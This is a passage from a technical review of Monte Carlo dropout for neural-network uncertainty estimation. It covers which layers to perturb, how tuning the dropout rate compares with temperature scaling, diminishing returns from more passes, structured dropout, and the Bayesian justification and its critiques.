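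The Rate-In algorithm sets the dropout rate separately for each layer and input. It inserts dropout, estimates how much information the layer's output has lost about the input, and adjusts the rate until the loss is close to a target. It needs no labels. With a target loss of 20%, the three accuracies were 0.48, 0.75 and 0.82, far better than with a constant rate of 0.20. Much of the advantage may come from adding less noise, since a constant rate of 0.10 did as well on colorectal tissue and better on blood cells. The user still has to choose the target.

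One way to avoid the loss of accuracy is to use the passes only to measure how much the outputs vary. Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, keep the deterministic output as the prediction and use the variance of the noisy outputs as its uncertainty. Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, similarly use disagreement between passes to warn a self-driving car that conditions are unlike those in its training data. They insert dropout with a rate of 0.2 after every two-dimensional convolution in a network that labels each pixel of a road scene, then run the network five times. However, the deterministic prediction remains as overconfident as before, so this approach cannot improve calibration.

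### Which layers to disturb

The position of the noise determines how much computation is needed, because the blocks before it give the same output in every pass and only have to run once. Suppose a network has 12 blocks that take equal amounts of computation, and T is 20. Noise that starts in the first block requires 20 full runs. Noise that starts in the seventh block requires the equivalent of 10.5 full runs. If only the last block has noise, the other 11 run once and the last one runs 20 times, which makes 31 block runs, or about 2.6 full runs.

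Noise just before the final linear layer is cheapest of all, but it may hardly change the prediction. If unit i contributes cᵢ to the logit in a two-class problem, dropout at rate p gives the logit a variance of

s² = p/(1−p) · Σᵢ cᵢ²

If a logit of 3 comes from 100 units contributing 0.03 each, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives the logit a standard deviation s of 0.1, and averaging lowers the confidence of 0.953 by less than 0.001. If 55 units contribute 0.3 each and the other 45 contribute −0.3 each, the logit is still 3, but s is 1 and the confidence falls to about 0.93. Last-layer dropout therefore lowers confidence noticeably only if large contributions cancel each other out. It also cannot detect mistakes in earlier layers, because every pass uses the same output from those layers. When dropout is applied only to the last layer, repeated passes are hardly necessary, since s can go straight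 into the approximate formula for the mean prediction.

Mi and colleagues found that dropout near the output worked poorly in a network that estimates each pixel's distance from the camera. The network had been trained with dropout only just before its last layer. With eight passes through this layer, the correlation between variance and error was 0.47 across images and 0.13 across pixels. Dropout inserted in the middle of the network, where it had not been used in training, gave correlations of 0.68 and 0.28. Gaussian noise did slightly better, with 0.71 and 0.29.

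The comparison somewhat favours the inserted noise, because the researchers report it at its best layer and strength, whereas the position of the original dropout was fixed. In several networks, they found that dropout works best in intermediate layers, which they attribute to redundancy in those layers. Disturbances that barely increased the error, which they call "tolerable", gave the most informative variances.

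Which layers are most sensitive depends on the architecture. Zeevi and colleagues found that dropout removed much more information from the later, decoding half of a medical image network than from its first half. In three networks trained on everyday photographs, the early layers lost about half their information at dropout rates between 0.05 and 0.15. Measuring accuracy with noise in one part of the network at a time is therefore worthwhile before adding noise to all of it.

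### Tuning the rate on labelled data is a form of calibration

Loquercio and colleagues choose the dropout rate after training by trying 20 rates and keeping the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled data. Temperature scaling fits the temperature τ by the same criterion. Both methods use labels to adjust one number so that the predicted uncertainty matches the errors.

In the last-layer example, tuning the dropout rate and temperature scaling can give almost the same probabilities. With 55 contributions of 0.3 and 45 of −0.3, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increases s from 1 to 3. The divisor √(1 + πs²/8) then increases from 1.18 to 2.13, and the confidence falls from 0.93 to about 0.80. If every review had this logit and 80% of the predicted labels were right, a search over dropout rates would settle near 0.5. Temperature scaling would find a τ of about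 2.16, close to the dropout divisor, and would need a single division instead of many passes.

In real networks, the match is looser because the noise varies between inputs. The rate is also a less convenient setting than τ because it can change the predicted labels and the accuracy, and in this example it can only reduce confidence.

For regression, Ledda and colleagues separate the two steps. They multiply every variance by one scale factor:

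C = average of (squared error / variance) over the labelled validation data

This value of C gives the best NLL at a given dropout rate, so they can search over the rates and calculate C for each. If a very low rate makes the variances 100 times too small, a C of 100 corrects their overall size. The labels then set the size of the uncertainty, and the passes determine only which inputs get more of it.

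Good NLL did not guarantee good calibration here either. In the crowd-counting experiments, the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the prediction intervals was above 0.3 in most cases after scaling, out of a maximum of 0.5. The researchers reduced the gap by adjusting C again, which made NLL slightly worse.

Searching over settings can improve calibration a lot. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, trained classifiers on synthetic points arranged in two circles. On the least noisy version, standard MC dropout had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.072. A loss function that also penalises uncertain predictions reduced it to 0.054, and the best of three search methods reduced it to 0.034. The search also covered other settings, such as the number of units, and involved retraining,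 so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the dropout rate.

Tuned MC dropout should therefore be compared with a deterministic pass whose temperature was fitted on the same labelled data. Comparing it with an uncorrected deterministic pass is unfair, because the uncorrected pass has not used that data. In the language-model experiments of Melis and colleagues, averaging beat the temperature-fitted pass only when the dropout rate was tuned, and then only narrowly.

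### An experiment with 19 fine-tuned transformers

Caiado and Hahsler (2026) ran the broadest test of how much dropout fine-tuned language models tolerate, in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*. They tested 19 transformers with roughly 4 to 355 million parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model for five epochs on 800 examples and tested it on 200.

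Every example asks for a true-or-false answer. Half come from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each of these gives a passage, a question, and either the right answer or the answer to a different question. The researchers call this the memory task. The other half, which they call the reasoning task, come from HellaSwag and pair a description of an everyday event with a correct or incorrect continuation.

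They varied dropout separately in the attention layers, which combine information from different words, and the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation on its own. They ran 100 passes for each of the 95 combinations of model and dropout setting. The table gives the average accuracy over all 19 models.

| Dropout in attention / feed-forward layers | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
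| 0 / 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

A dropout rate of 0.6 in either type of layer destroyed most of the models' ability on the memory task. Average reasoning accuracy was at chance even without dropout, so dropout could hardly lower it. This weakens Caiado and Hahsler's conclusion that reasoning is much more robust to dropout than memory.

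Ten of the 19 models were less accurate at the common rate of 0.1 than with a deterministic pass. These are the five largest drops.

| Model | Deterministic | Dropout at 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, previously trained on SQuAD 2 | 0.735 | 0.497 | −0.238 |
| ALBERT | 0.640 | 0.489 | −0.151 |
| DeBERTa-v3, base size | 0.800 | 0.700 | −0.100 |
| ELECTRA | 0.735 | 0.673 | −0.062 |
| SpanBERT | 0.745 | 0.701 | −0.044 |

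Caiado and Hahsler describe the degradation in these 10 models as severe, but in at least half of them the drop was no more than 4.4 percentage points. With 200 test items, an accuracy of 0.7 has a standard error of about 3 points, so some of the smaller drops may be chance. If dropout had no effect on average, we would expect about half of the models to do worse with it. The drops for RoBERTa and ALBERT are much too large to be chance.

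The noise alone may not have caused these losses. Between the deterministic setting and a dropout rate of 0.1, the average over all 19 models fell by only 1.4 points. Since the five models in the table lost 12 points on average, the other 14 must have gained about 2, although random noise normally makes single passes less accurate. The settings may therefore have differed in something besides the noise. The researchers set the dropout rates before loading each model and don't report which rates applied during fine-tuning.

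Two other results suggest that the dropout switches didn't always work as intended. ALBERT's accuracy varied between passes that should have been deterministic, with a standard deviation of 0.013. GPT-Neo's accuracy didn't vary at all over 100 passes with dropout. Caiado and Hahsler interpret this as great stability, but dropout may not have been active in that model.

The most important limitation for MC dropout is that Caiado and Hahsler never scored the mean prediction. They calculated the accuracy of each of the 100 passes and averaged those accuracies, so the experiment measures the effect of the noise without the benefit of averaging. The mean prediction could be much more accurate than the single passes if they make different mistakes, but not if they all fail on the same items, and the reported accuracies don't show which is the case. The paper also has no ECE, NLL or Brier scores,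 so it doesn't show whether averaging would have made any of the 19 models better calibrated.

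## Why do the gains level off, and after how many passes?

The gains level off because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between passes. For any network, five passes give 80% of the attainable reduction in squared error, and ten give 90%. That attainable reduction shrinks as ρ, the correlation between the errors of two passes, rises, and with dropout ρ is usually high. Estimating the spread on a single input takes many more passes than estimating the mean prediction.

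### The variance of an average of similar errors

Let the error of a pass be its probability that a review is positive minus the label, which is 1 or 0. Suppose that, across inputs, each pass's error has mean zero and variance σ², and that the errors of any two passes have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With T passes there are T variances of σ² and T(T−1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing the total by T² gives the variance of the average error:

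[Tσ² + T(T−1)ρσ²] / T² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/T]

Because the errors have mean zero, this is also the expected Brier score of the mean prediction. As T grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and ρ remains. T passes therefore reduce the squared error by (1−ρ)(1−1/T)σ², out of a possible (1−ρ)σ². This is a fraction 1−1/T of the attainable gain, regardless of ρ.

| Passes T | Share of attainable gain | Squared error if ρ = 0.5 | Squared error if ρ = 0.9 |
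|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.600 | 0.920 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.550 | 0.910 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.525 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.505 | 0.901 |
| no limit | 100% | 0.500 | 0.900 |

The squared errors are in units of σ². If ρ is 0.9, averaging unlimited passes removes only a tenth of the squared error of a single pass. Going from 10 passes to 100 takes ten times the computation and lowers the squared error by about 1%.

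Errors are correlated across passes, even though each pass drops its units independently, because all passes on an input share the error of their long-run mean prediction. For any one input, the passes scatter independently around that mean, but the mean's own error varies from input to input. ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from this common part. Averaging won't correct the error if the network misreads a sarcastic review whichever units are missing, if the test label is wrong, or if even people can't classify the review reliably. If the errors don't have mean zero, the square of their mean also stays in the Brier score at every T.

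The formula also gives the number of passes needed to beat the deterministic pass. For the earlier classifier with a logit of 3 and noise of s = 2, the Brier score after T passes is 0.165 + 0.035/T when 80% of the labels are right. After three passes it is 0.177, which is better than the deterministic pass's 0.183. When 98% of the labels are right, the score is 0.032 + 0.035/T, which stays above the deterministic pass's 0.020 for any number of passes.

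Two passes over a large labelled test set are enough to estimate the limit that the Brier score approaches as the number of passes T grows. Since the score is a constant plus a multiple of 1/T, the limit is twice the score of the two-pass average minus the average score of the single passes. In the example, this is 2 × 0.1825 − 0.200 = 0.165.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) follows roughly the same pattern. If the passes give the true class a long-run mean probability p with variance s², the NLL of a T-pass average exceeds its limit by about s²/(2Tp²). Expected calibration error (ECE) has no such rule, but it often falls with T too. A single pass takes both its label and its confidence from the same noisy probabilities, so noise that raises a class's probability makes the pass both more likely to predict that class and too confident in it. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found very poor calibration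 on CIFAR-10 with one pass or one network, and ECE fell sharply as they averaged more passes or networks. The fall was much smaller for ordinary MC dropout than for deep ensembles.

### Why the passes make similar mistakes

Passes through one network share nearly all their weights. *Ex uno plures* (Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu, 2021) gives typical dropout rates of around 10% to 20%. At 10%, a unit that is active in one pass has a 90% chance of being active in the next. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, the passes also come from a single training run. Zhang and colleagues (2019) add that neighbouring positions in an image carry similar information, so when dropout removes a single unit from an image network, its neighbours still pass on most of what it would have contributed.

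Both papers measure the similarity of the mistakes by interrater agreement. If cₖ is the number of passes that classify input k correctly, n the number of inputs and a the average accuracy of the passes, then

agreement = 1 − Σₖ cₖ(T−cₖ) / [n T(T−1) a(1−a)]

The product cₖ(T−cₖ) counts the pairs of passes in which one is right and the other wrong on input k. Agreement is 1 if all passes fail on the same inputs, and about 0 if their mistakes are independent. Agreement equals the correlation between the right-or-wrong outcomes of two passes, pooled over all pairs, so it estimates ρ, although the ρ of the probability errors may differ somewhat.

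The 2021 paper gives these values for ResNet-18, with 30 passes for MC dropout and five networks in the deep ensemble.

| | CIFAR-10, MC dropout | CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | CIFAR-100, MC dropout | CIFAR-100, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrater agreement | 0.708 | 0.581 | 0.776 | 0.652 |
| Average accuracy of one member | 93.4% | 93.4% | 71.3% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy of the average | 94.4% | 94.8% | 73.3% | 76.7% |

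Even separately trained networks agree on many of their mistakes, presumably because some images are hard for all of them. If we use these agreement values as ρ, unlimited dropout passes could remove 22% of a single pass's error variance on CIFAR-100, while five separate networks would remove 28% of a single network's (0.8 × 0.348). On CIFAR-10, the figures are 29% and 34%. By this rough calculation, training four more networks would reduce error variance more than any number of passes through one network.

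The earlier equation for the Brier score of the mean is an instance of the error–ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in the 1990s. The decomposition separates the quality of the members from their diversity. For an input with label y, let hₜ be the probability from pass t and H the mean of these probabilities:

(H − y)² = (1/T) Σₜ (hₜ − y)² − (1/T) Σₜ (hₜ − H)²

The equation follows from writing hₜ − y as (hₜ − H) + (H − y), squaring it and averaging over the passes. The cross term vanishes because the differences hₜ − H add up to zero. The equation's last term, the variance between passes, is the ambiguity. The equation requires no assumption about correlations. If the passes have equal variances and correlations, the ambiguity averages (1−ρ)(1−1/T)σ² over the inputs, which leads back to the first formula.

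The decomposition shows why a higher dropout rate doesn't reliably help. It raises the ambiguity but also makes each pass less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues raised the rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, calibration could improve, but accuracy and NLL got significantly worse.

It also helps to explain the accuracies in the table, although the match is only approximate because accuracy isn't a squared error. On CIFAR-10, one dropout pass is as accurate as one separately trained network, so the ensemble's advantage of 0.4 percentage points comes from greater diversity. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's advantage is 3.4 points, of which 1.4 are due to better single members and 2.0 to a larger gain from averaging.

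The same networks differed even more in calibration. The 2021 paper reports these ECEs, using a larger network, ResNet-50, for the last two datasets.

| Dataset | Deterministic | MC dropout, 30 passes | Deep ensemble, 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0408 | 0.0202 | 0.0110 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 0.0902 | 0.0377 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 0.196 | 0.171 | 0.0725 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.164 | 0.0871 | 0.0336 |

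MC dropout improved the ECE on all four datasets, and the deep ensemble improved it much more. The CIFAR-10 improvement is doubtful, because a second table in the same paper gives MC dropout an ECE of 0.0415 there, slightly worse than the deterministic network's. With a different architecture, a Wide ResNet, MC dropout also failed to improve on the deterministic network's ECE on CIFAR-10 (0.024 against 0.023), but it did on CIFAR-100 (0.050 against 0.086). On the bird images, MC dropout had a slightly worse NLL than the deterministic network (2.49 against 2.45).

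These results date from 2021 and concern image networks trained with dropout from the start. They are good evidence that similarity between passes limits the gain, but weaker evidence of how large the gain would be in a fine-tuned language model, where ρ could be higher or lower.

### The spread takes more passes than the mean

For a single input, the mean of T passes typically differs from the long-run mean by about s/√T, where s is the standard deviation between passes. If s is 0.1, the typical error after ten passes is 0.03, which adds only 0.001 to the expected Brier score. The error matters more when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off. Suppose a firm sends every review with a confidence below 0.90 to a human, and one review has a long-run mean of 0.92. That review would fall below the cut-off in about a quarter of runs with ten passes, but only about 2% of runs with 100.

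Estimating the variance is harder. If the outputs are normally distributed, T−1 times the ratio of estimated to true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with T−1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has mean T−1 and variance 2(T−1), so the estimate has a relative standard error of √(2/(T−1)).

| Passes T | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative standard error of the variance | 71% | 47% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 10% |

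Averaging ten passes achieves 90% of the attainable gain in the mean prediction, but the variance estimate for a single input is still uncertain by almost half.

Suppose the true variance is twice as large for one review as for another. Under the same assumption, five passes would rank the two reviews in the wrong order 26% of the time, ten passes 16% of the time, and 50 passes less than 1% of the time. Much of this noise cancels over a whole test set, so a few passes can estimate the average spread well even though they can't reliably compare two inputs.

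The variance across passes is often harder to estimate for real predicted probabilities than for normally distributed ones. When a network is confident, most passes give a probability close to 1 and a few give one far below, so the estimate depends on whether any of those few are sampled. With T passes, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is √(2/(T−1) + k/T), where k is the distribution's excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. An exponential distribution has k = 6, which gives an error of 91% at ten passes and 28% at 100.

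Dividing by T in the variance, as the definition above does, also makes the estimate too small. On average it is 1−1/T times the true variance, which is 20% too low with five passes and 2% too low with 50. This doesn't affect the ranking of inputs given the same number of passes, but a cut-off chosen with T = 50 will flag too few inputs if the system later runs with T = 5.

Mutual information has much the same problem. In a two-class task, when the passes give similar predictions, it is close to the variance divided by 2p̄(1−p̄), where p̄ is the mean prediction. For the three passes at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, this gives 0.0165/(2 × 0.88 × 0.12) = 0.078, which matches the exact value to three decimals. The entropy and confidence of the mean prediction depend only on the mean, so they settle after fewer passes.

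### Measured curves

Experiments broadly agree with these calculations, but they differ in what they measure. *CLUE* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) compared different numbers of passes in classification and regression. CLUE is a training method that penalises the squared difference between a network's uncertainty and its loss.

| Task and score | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
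| ImageNet photographs, ECE | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | – |
| CIFAR-100 images, ECE | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |
| New York taxi fares, NLL | – | 4.48 | 2.45 | 2.33 | 1.89 |
| Million Song dataset, NLL | – | 7.33 | 4.39 | 3.77 | 3.70 |
| Boston house prices, NLL | – | 3.30 | 2.79 | 2.08 | 2.40 |

Going from one pass to 20 changed almost nothing in classification, but extra passes helped a great deal in regression, mostly between five and ten. Mendes and colleagues explain that a classifier outputs a full set of probabilities in every pass, whereas their regression networks output a single number, so the uncertainty has to be estimated entirely from the differences between passes.

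Noise in the variance estimate helps explain why the regression curves start steeply. NLL for a normal distribution includes the squared error divided by the estimated variance, so the NLL becomes very large when the estimate is much too small. Under normality, estimating the variance from T passes, with division by T−1, inflates the average ratio by a factor of (T−1)/(T−3), which is 2 at five passes, 1.29 at ten and 1.04 at 50. However, the researchers also changed the number of passes during training, so the curves don't isolate the effect of T at test time.

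Another regression experiment needed even more passes. In *Dropout Strikes Back* (Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov, 2020), the log-likelihood of ordinary MC dropout on a ship-propulsion dataset took more than 100 passes to converge.

For classifiers, far fewer passes are usually enough to estimate the mean. *UAT-LITE* reports diminishing returns beyond five passes, and Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that 30 were enough for MC dropout to reach its best performance. Grefsrud and colleagues used 200 passes on their synthetic two-class data and saw no significant change in their results with 50 or 500. Little can be inferred about the minimum from that comparison, because 50 passes already provide 98% of the attainable gain in squared error.

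Bhandary, Hochgeschwender and colleagues (2020) tested 5 to 30 passes in *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds*. Their network assigns a class, such as road or car, to every point in a laser scan of a street. More passes improved both accuracy and the overlap between predicted and true regions, especially at higher dropout rates. The variance formula predicts this, since higher dropout adds more noise for averaging to remove. But segmentation was best overall at a dropout rate of 0.1 and much worse at 0.4.

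Their deep ensembles provide a rough check of the 1−1/T rule. The mean overlap score was 0.449 with one network and levelled off at about 0.484 as more were added. Two networks achieved 57% of this gain, four achieved 69% and six achieved 89%, compared with predictions of 50%, 75% and 83%. An exact match isn't expected, because the overlap score isn't a squared error.

The spread needed more passes in a study of sensor alignment. Cocheteux, Moreau and Davoine (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration*, trained a network to estimate the position and angle of a laser scanner relative to a camera. "Calibration" in their title refers to this alignment, not confidence. They scored prediction intervals with a measure that penalises wide intervals and those that miss the true value. Most of the improvement came between 5 and 25 passes, and they chose 25.

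Cocheteux and colleagues built 90% intervals from the spread alone, assuming a normal distribution. The intervals contained the true value only 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the direction of movement or rotation. With 25 passes, noise in the variance would by itself reduce coverage only to about 89%, so more passes could not have fixed the main problem. The rest of the shortfall suggests errors that the passes share, which do not show up in the spread. The researchers corrected the interval widths using held-out data.

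A more precise spread may also bring no practical benefit. *Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (Blok, Elchaoui Elghor and colleagues, 2021) used MC dropout to choose which photographs to label next when fine-tuning a network to outline broccoli heads and identify diseases and damage. The network's certainty estimates were more consistent with 40 passes than with 20, but the networks trained on the chosen photographs were no better with 40. The difference was statistically significant in three of 13 training rounds, and 20 passes did better in all three, by at most 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The dropout rate mattered far more. After training on 300 photographs, the score was 35.8 with a rate of 0.25 and 17.5 with a rate of 0.75.

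For a classifier's mean prediction, 10 passes are a reasonable default, and going beyond 20 adds little. Ranking individual inputs by the spread of their predictions may take 50 or more. One experiment is enough to measure how the gains level off for a particular network. After storing the outputs of 100 passes over a held-out set, someone can score the averages of the first 2, 5, 10 or 50 without running the network again.

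### Making the passes differ more

Some methods try to get more from each pass instead of adding passes. The diversity sampling of Tsymbalov and colleagues needs no retraining, but the network must already have dropout layers. Ordinary dropout chooses units at random, although many units in a trained layer have highly correlated outputs. It may keep most of one correlated group and little of another, which makes the layer's output noisy and slows convergence.

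The method first runs a representative set of inputs, which need no labels, through the network and calculates the correlations between the units of each layer. It then randomly draws the set of units to keep from a determinantal point process, which gives each set a probability proportional to the determinant of its units' correlation matrix. For two units with correlation c, the determinant is 1 − c², so a pair with a correlation of 0.95 has about a tenth of the probability of an uncorrelated pair. Finally, the method rescales the remaining units as ordinary dropout does, but with each unit's own probability of being kept.

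The computation needed to draw one set of units grows with the cube of the layer's size, but the sets can be drawn in advance and reused for every input, so the passes themselves hardly take longer. On each of six small regression datasets, either this method or a variant that keeps a fixed number of units had the best log-likelihood. The method already worked well with ten passes. A simpler version, which keeps units independently but favours those outside large groups, did worse than ordinary dropout on inputs like the training data.

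The regression experiments show that fewer passes can be enough, but they measure likelihood, not ρ, so they don't show whether the procedure makes the errors of two passes less correlated. The procedure makes the units within one pass different from each other, which doesn't necessarily reduce that correlation. Bhandary and colleagues suggest choosing each pass's dropped units to differ from those of earlier passes, which would address the correlation more directly, but they didn't test the idea.

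Structured dropout removes larger parts of an image network, so neighbouring units can't compensate. In the 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues dropped small patches, whole channels (the outputs of one image filter) or whole blocks of layers. They trained the networks with the same kind of dropout, so these results require retraining. They measured ECE over 30 passes at each method's best dropout rate, and agreement over five passes at a rate of 0.1.

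| What dropout removes | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 agreement | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.696 | 0.016 | 0.790 | 0.093 |
| Patches | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.708 | 0.055 |
| Channels | 0.615 | 0.009 | 0.690 | 0.036 |
| Blocks of layers | 0.512 | 0.014 | 0.720 | 0.031 |
| Nothing (deep ensemble of 5) | 0.586 | 0.015 | 0.660 | 0.050 |

All three structured methods had lower agreement and lower ECE than ordinary dropout on both datasets, but lower agreement did not always mean better calibration. On CIFAR-100, dropping channels or blocks gave a lower ECE than the deep ensemble despite higher agreement. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropping blocks gave the highest agreement of all the methods and the lowest ECE. Structured dropout may therefore also improve calibration in other ways, for example by softening the probabilities more.

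The clearest test of the role of ρ is in the 2021 paper, where Zhang and colleagues randomly divided the weights of one network into five groups that don't overlap and trained each group as a separate small network. On CIFAR-100, each small network was about as accurate as one pass of MC dropout (71.4% against 71.3%), but the agreement was lower (0.655 against 0.776). Averaging these five more varied networks gave an accuracy of 75.1% and an ECE of 0.046, better than the 73.3% and 0.090 from 30 dropout passes. Choosing the groups more carefully and fixing the last layer reduced the ECE further, to 0.019. The method needs about as much memory as a single network, but it takes as long to train as a deep ensemble, so it doesn't help someone who has only a finished network.

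## Does the spread between passes show what the network does not know?

The spread measures how much a prediction depends on particular units of the network, not how much the network has learned about that kind of input. In small experiments, the spread often stayed the same in regions without training data. There is a Bayesian argument that it should reflect missing data, but several of the argument's premises are doubtful, and more of them fail for fine-tuned networks.

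### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the review classifier gives two reviews each a 50% probability of being positive. One calls a film "so bad it's good", and human readers would split evenly over it. The other is in Finnish, and all the training reviews were in English. The uncertainty about the first review is aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and more examples won't remove it. The uncertainty about the second is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data, and Finnish training examples would reduce it. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) add in *Concrete Dropout* that better measurements, such as from a more precise sensor, can still reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

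*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a coin to illustrate the difference between epistemic uncertainty and the unpredictability of each toss. If every bias is equally plausible at first, the belief about the chance of heads has a standard deviation of 0.22 after one head and one tail, 0.05 after 50 of each, and 0.016 after 500 of each. The epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero, while the next toss remains as unpredictable as before.

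If the passes were samples from the correct posterior over the network's weights, their mutual information would measure epistemic uncertainty and their average entropy would measure aleatoric uncertainty. Many papers take this for granted. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, labels the variance between passes "epistemic". *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) points out that even the correct posterior doesn't include how the predictions would change with a different architecture.

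### The Bayesian argument for dropout

Gal and Ghahramani argue that the passes do approximate such draws.

1. Before training, assume that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/ℓ². This is the prior. Combining it with the N training examples gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is. The Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior.
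2. The posterior is too complicated to calculate, so fit a simpler distribution q to it by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior. This method is called variational inference, and it amounts to minimising

   −E_q[log p(labels | inputs, weights)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

3. Let q be the distribution that dropout produces. It starts from one set of weights M and sets all the outgoing weights of a unit to zero with probability p.
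4. Training with dropout estimates the first term, using one random choice of dropped units per example. The second term is approximately (1−p)ℓ²/2 · ‖M‖², plus terms that don't depend on M. This has the same form as weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights.
5. Training with dropout and weight decay therefore fits q to the posterior, and each stochastic pass at test time uses a draw from q.

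The derivation requires dropout before every layer of weights and the right amount of weight decay. For a classifier, the coefficient on the squared weights should be (1−p)ℓ²/(2N). With p = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, this is 0.00056 for 800 examples and 0.0000056 for 80,000. Using the same weight decay for both datasets implicitly changes the prior.

The second step also has a technical gap. Dropout can produce only a finite number of weight settings, but the posterior spreads its probability over a continuum, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) calls the objective ill-defined for this kind of reason, although Ghahramani is one of the argument's two originators. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, avoids the problem by restricting the weights to the finitely many values that a computer can represent. The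 divergence is then finite and leads to the same training objective for M. The gap is therefore less damaging than doubt about whether q resembles the posterior at all.

### Why the spread may not shrink as the data grow

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as examples accumulate. In a 2016 workshop paper, Osband objected that with a fixed dropout rate the spread need not fall, and Verdoja and Kyrki later corrected and extended his example. It is the linear layer whose variance formula appeared earlier. The layer predicts one number f by adding up K weights that all converge to the same value w, and dropout removes each weight with probability p. The output then has

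mean = K(1−p)w and variance = Kp(1−p)w²

Training minimises the expected squared distance between f and the average label ȳ, which is the variance plus (mean − ȳ)². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = ȳ / (K(1−p) + p)

This solution doesn't depend on the number of examples, so with K = 500, ȳ = 10 and p = 0.2, the variance stays at the 0.050 calculated earlier, whether there are 32 examples or 32,000. If the labels have a noise variance of 1, the Bayesian posterior variance is about 1/N for N examples, which is 0.031 for 32 examples and 0.00031 for 3,200.

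In the same example, adding 90 to every label multiplies the variance by 100, because the variance is proportional to ȳ², although the data are exactly as informative as before. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a larger, nonlinear network on noisy labels with a constant average of 0.5. When its last layer had a bias term, a constant that dropout doesn't affect, training put the 0.5 there and set the weights to zero, so the passes had no spread. Without the bias term, the spread was the same for every input and grew with the dropout rate.

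Osband and colleagues prove a related result for any architecture. Dropout training minimises an average loss, and copying every training example a thousand times doesn't change that average. The best weights and the spread therefore stay the same, whereas a Bayesian model that treated the copies as new observations would become more certain. Osband and colleagues call the result "somewhat contrived". It also assumes a fixed weight decay, although the variational argument requires weight decay to fall as N rises. Correcting for this wouldn't help in Osband's example, because weaker weight decay lets w grow slightly, which increases the spread.

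### Letting the network learn its dropout rate

Gal and colleagues largely accept this objection. They describe a fixed rate as a "degeneracy", because the network can then reduce its spread only by shrinking weights that it needs to fit the data. Their method, Concrete Dropout, learns the rate along with the weights. Since a network can't follow a gradient through on-or-off choices, the method replaces them during training with continuous values that mostly lie close to 0 or 1. For a layer with K inputs, the training loss per example gains the term

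(1/N) · [ (1−p)ℓ²/2 · ‖M‖² − K·H(p) ], where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards 0.5 when data are scarce. As N grows, the ordinary loss pulls the rate towards zero. The following values come from applying the same objective to Osband's example without the weight penalty, which is negligible here.

| Examples N | Bayesian variance | Variance at fixed p = 0.2 | Learned p | Variance at learned p |
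|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 3,200 | 0.00031 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.065 |
| 32,000 | 0.000031 | 0.050 | 0.0016 | 0.00033 |

The spread now falls as data accumulate, but not at the right speed. It is about 200 times too large with 3,200 examples and ten times too large with 32,000. With 320,000 examples, the learned dropout rate is practically zero and the spread is far too small. Osband and colleagues note that, in general, Concrete Dropout improves the approximation with more data, but there is no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it gets.

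Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on noisy points along a straight line. As expected, the learned dropout rates fell with more data, from near 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread between passes also decreased. On nine small regression datasets, learned rates did about as well as a hand-tuned rate. Among four methods, their average rank for log-likelihood was 2.44, compared with 2.56 for the hand-tuned rate. Learned rates also improved calibration in a network that labels the pixels of road scenes.

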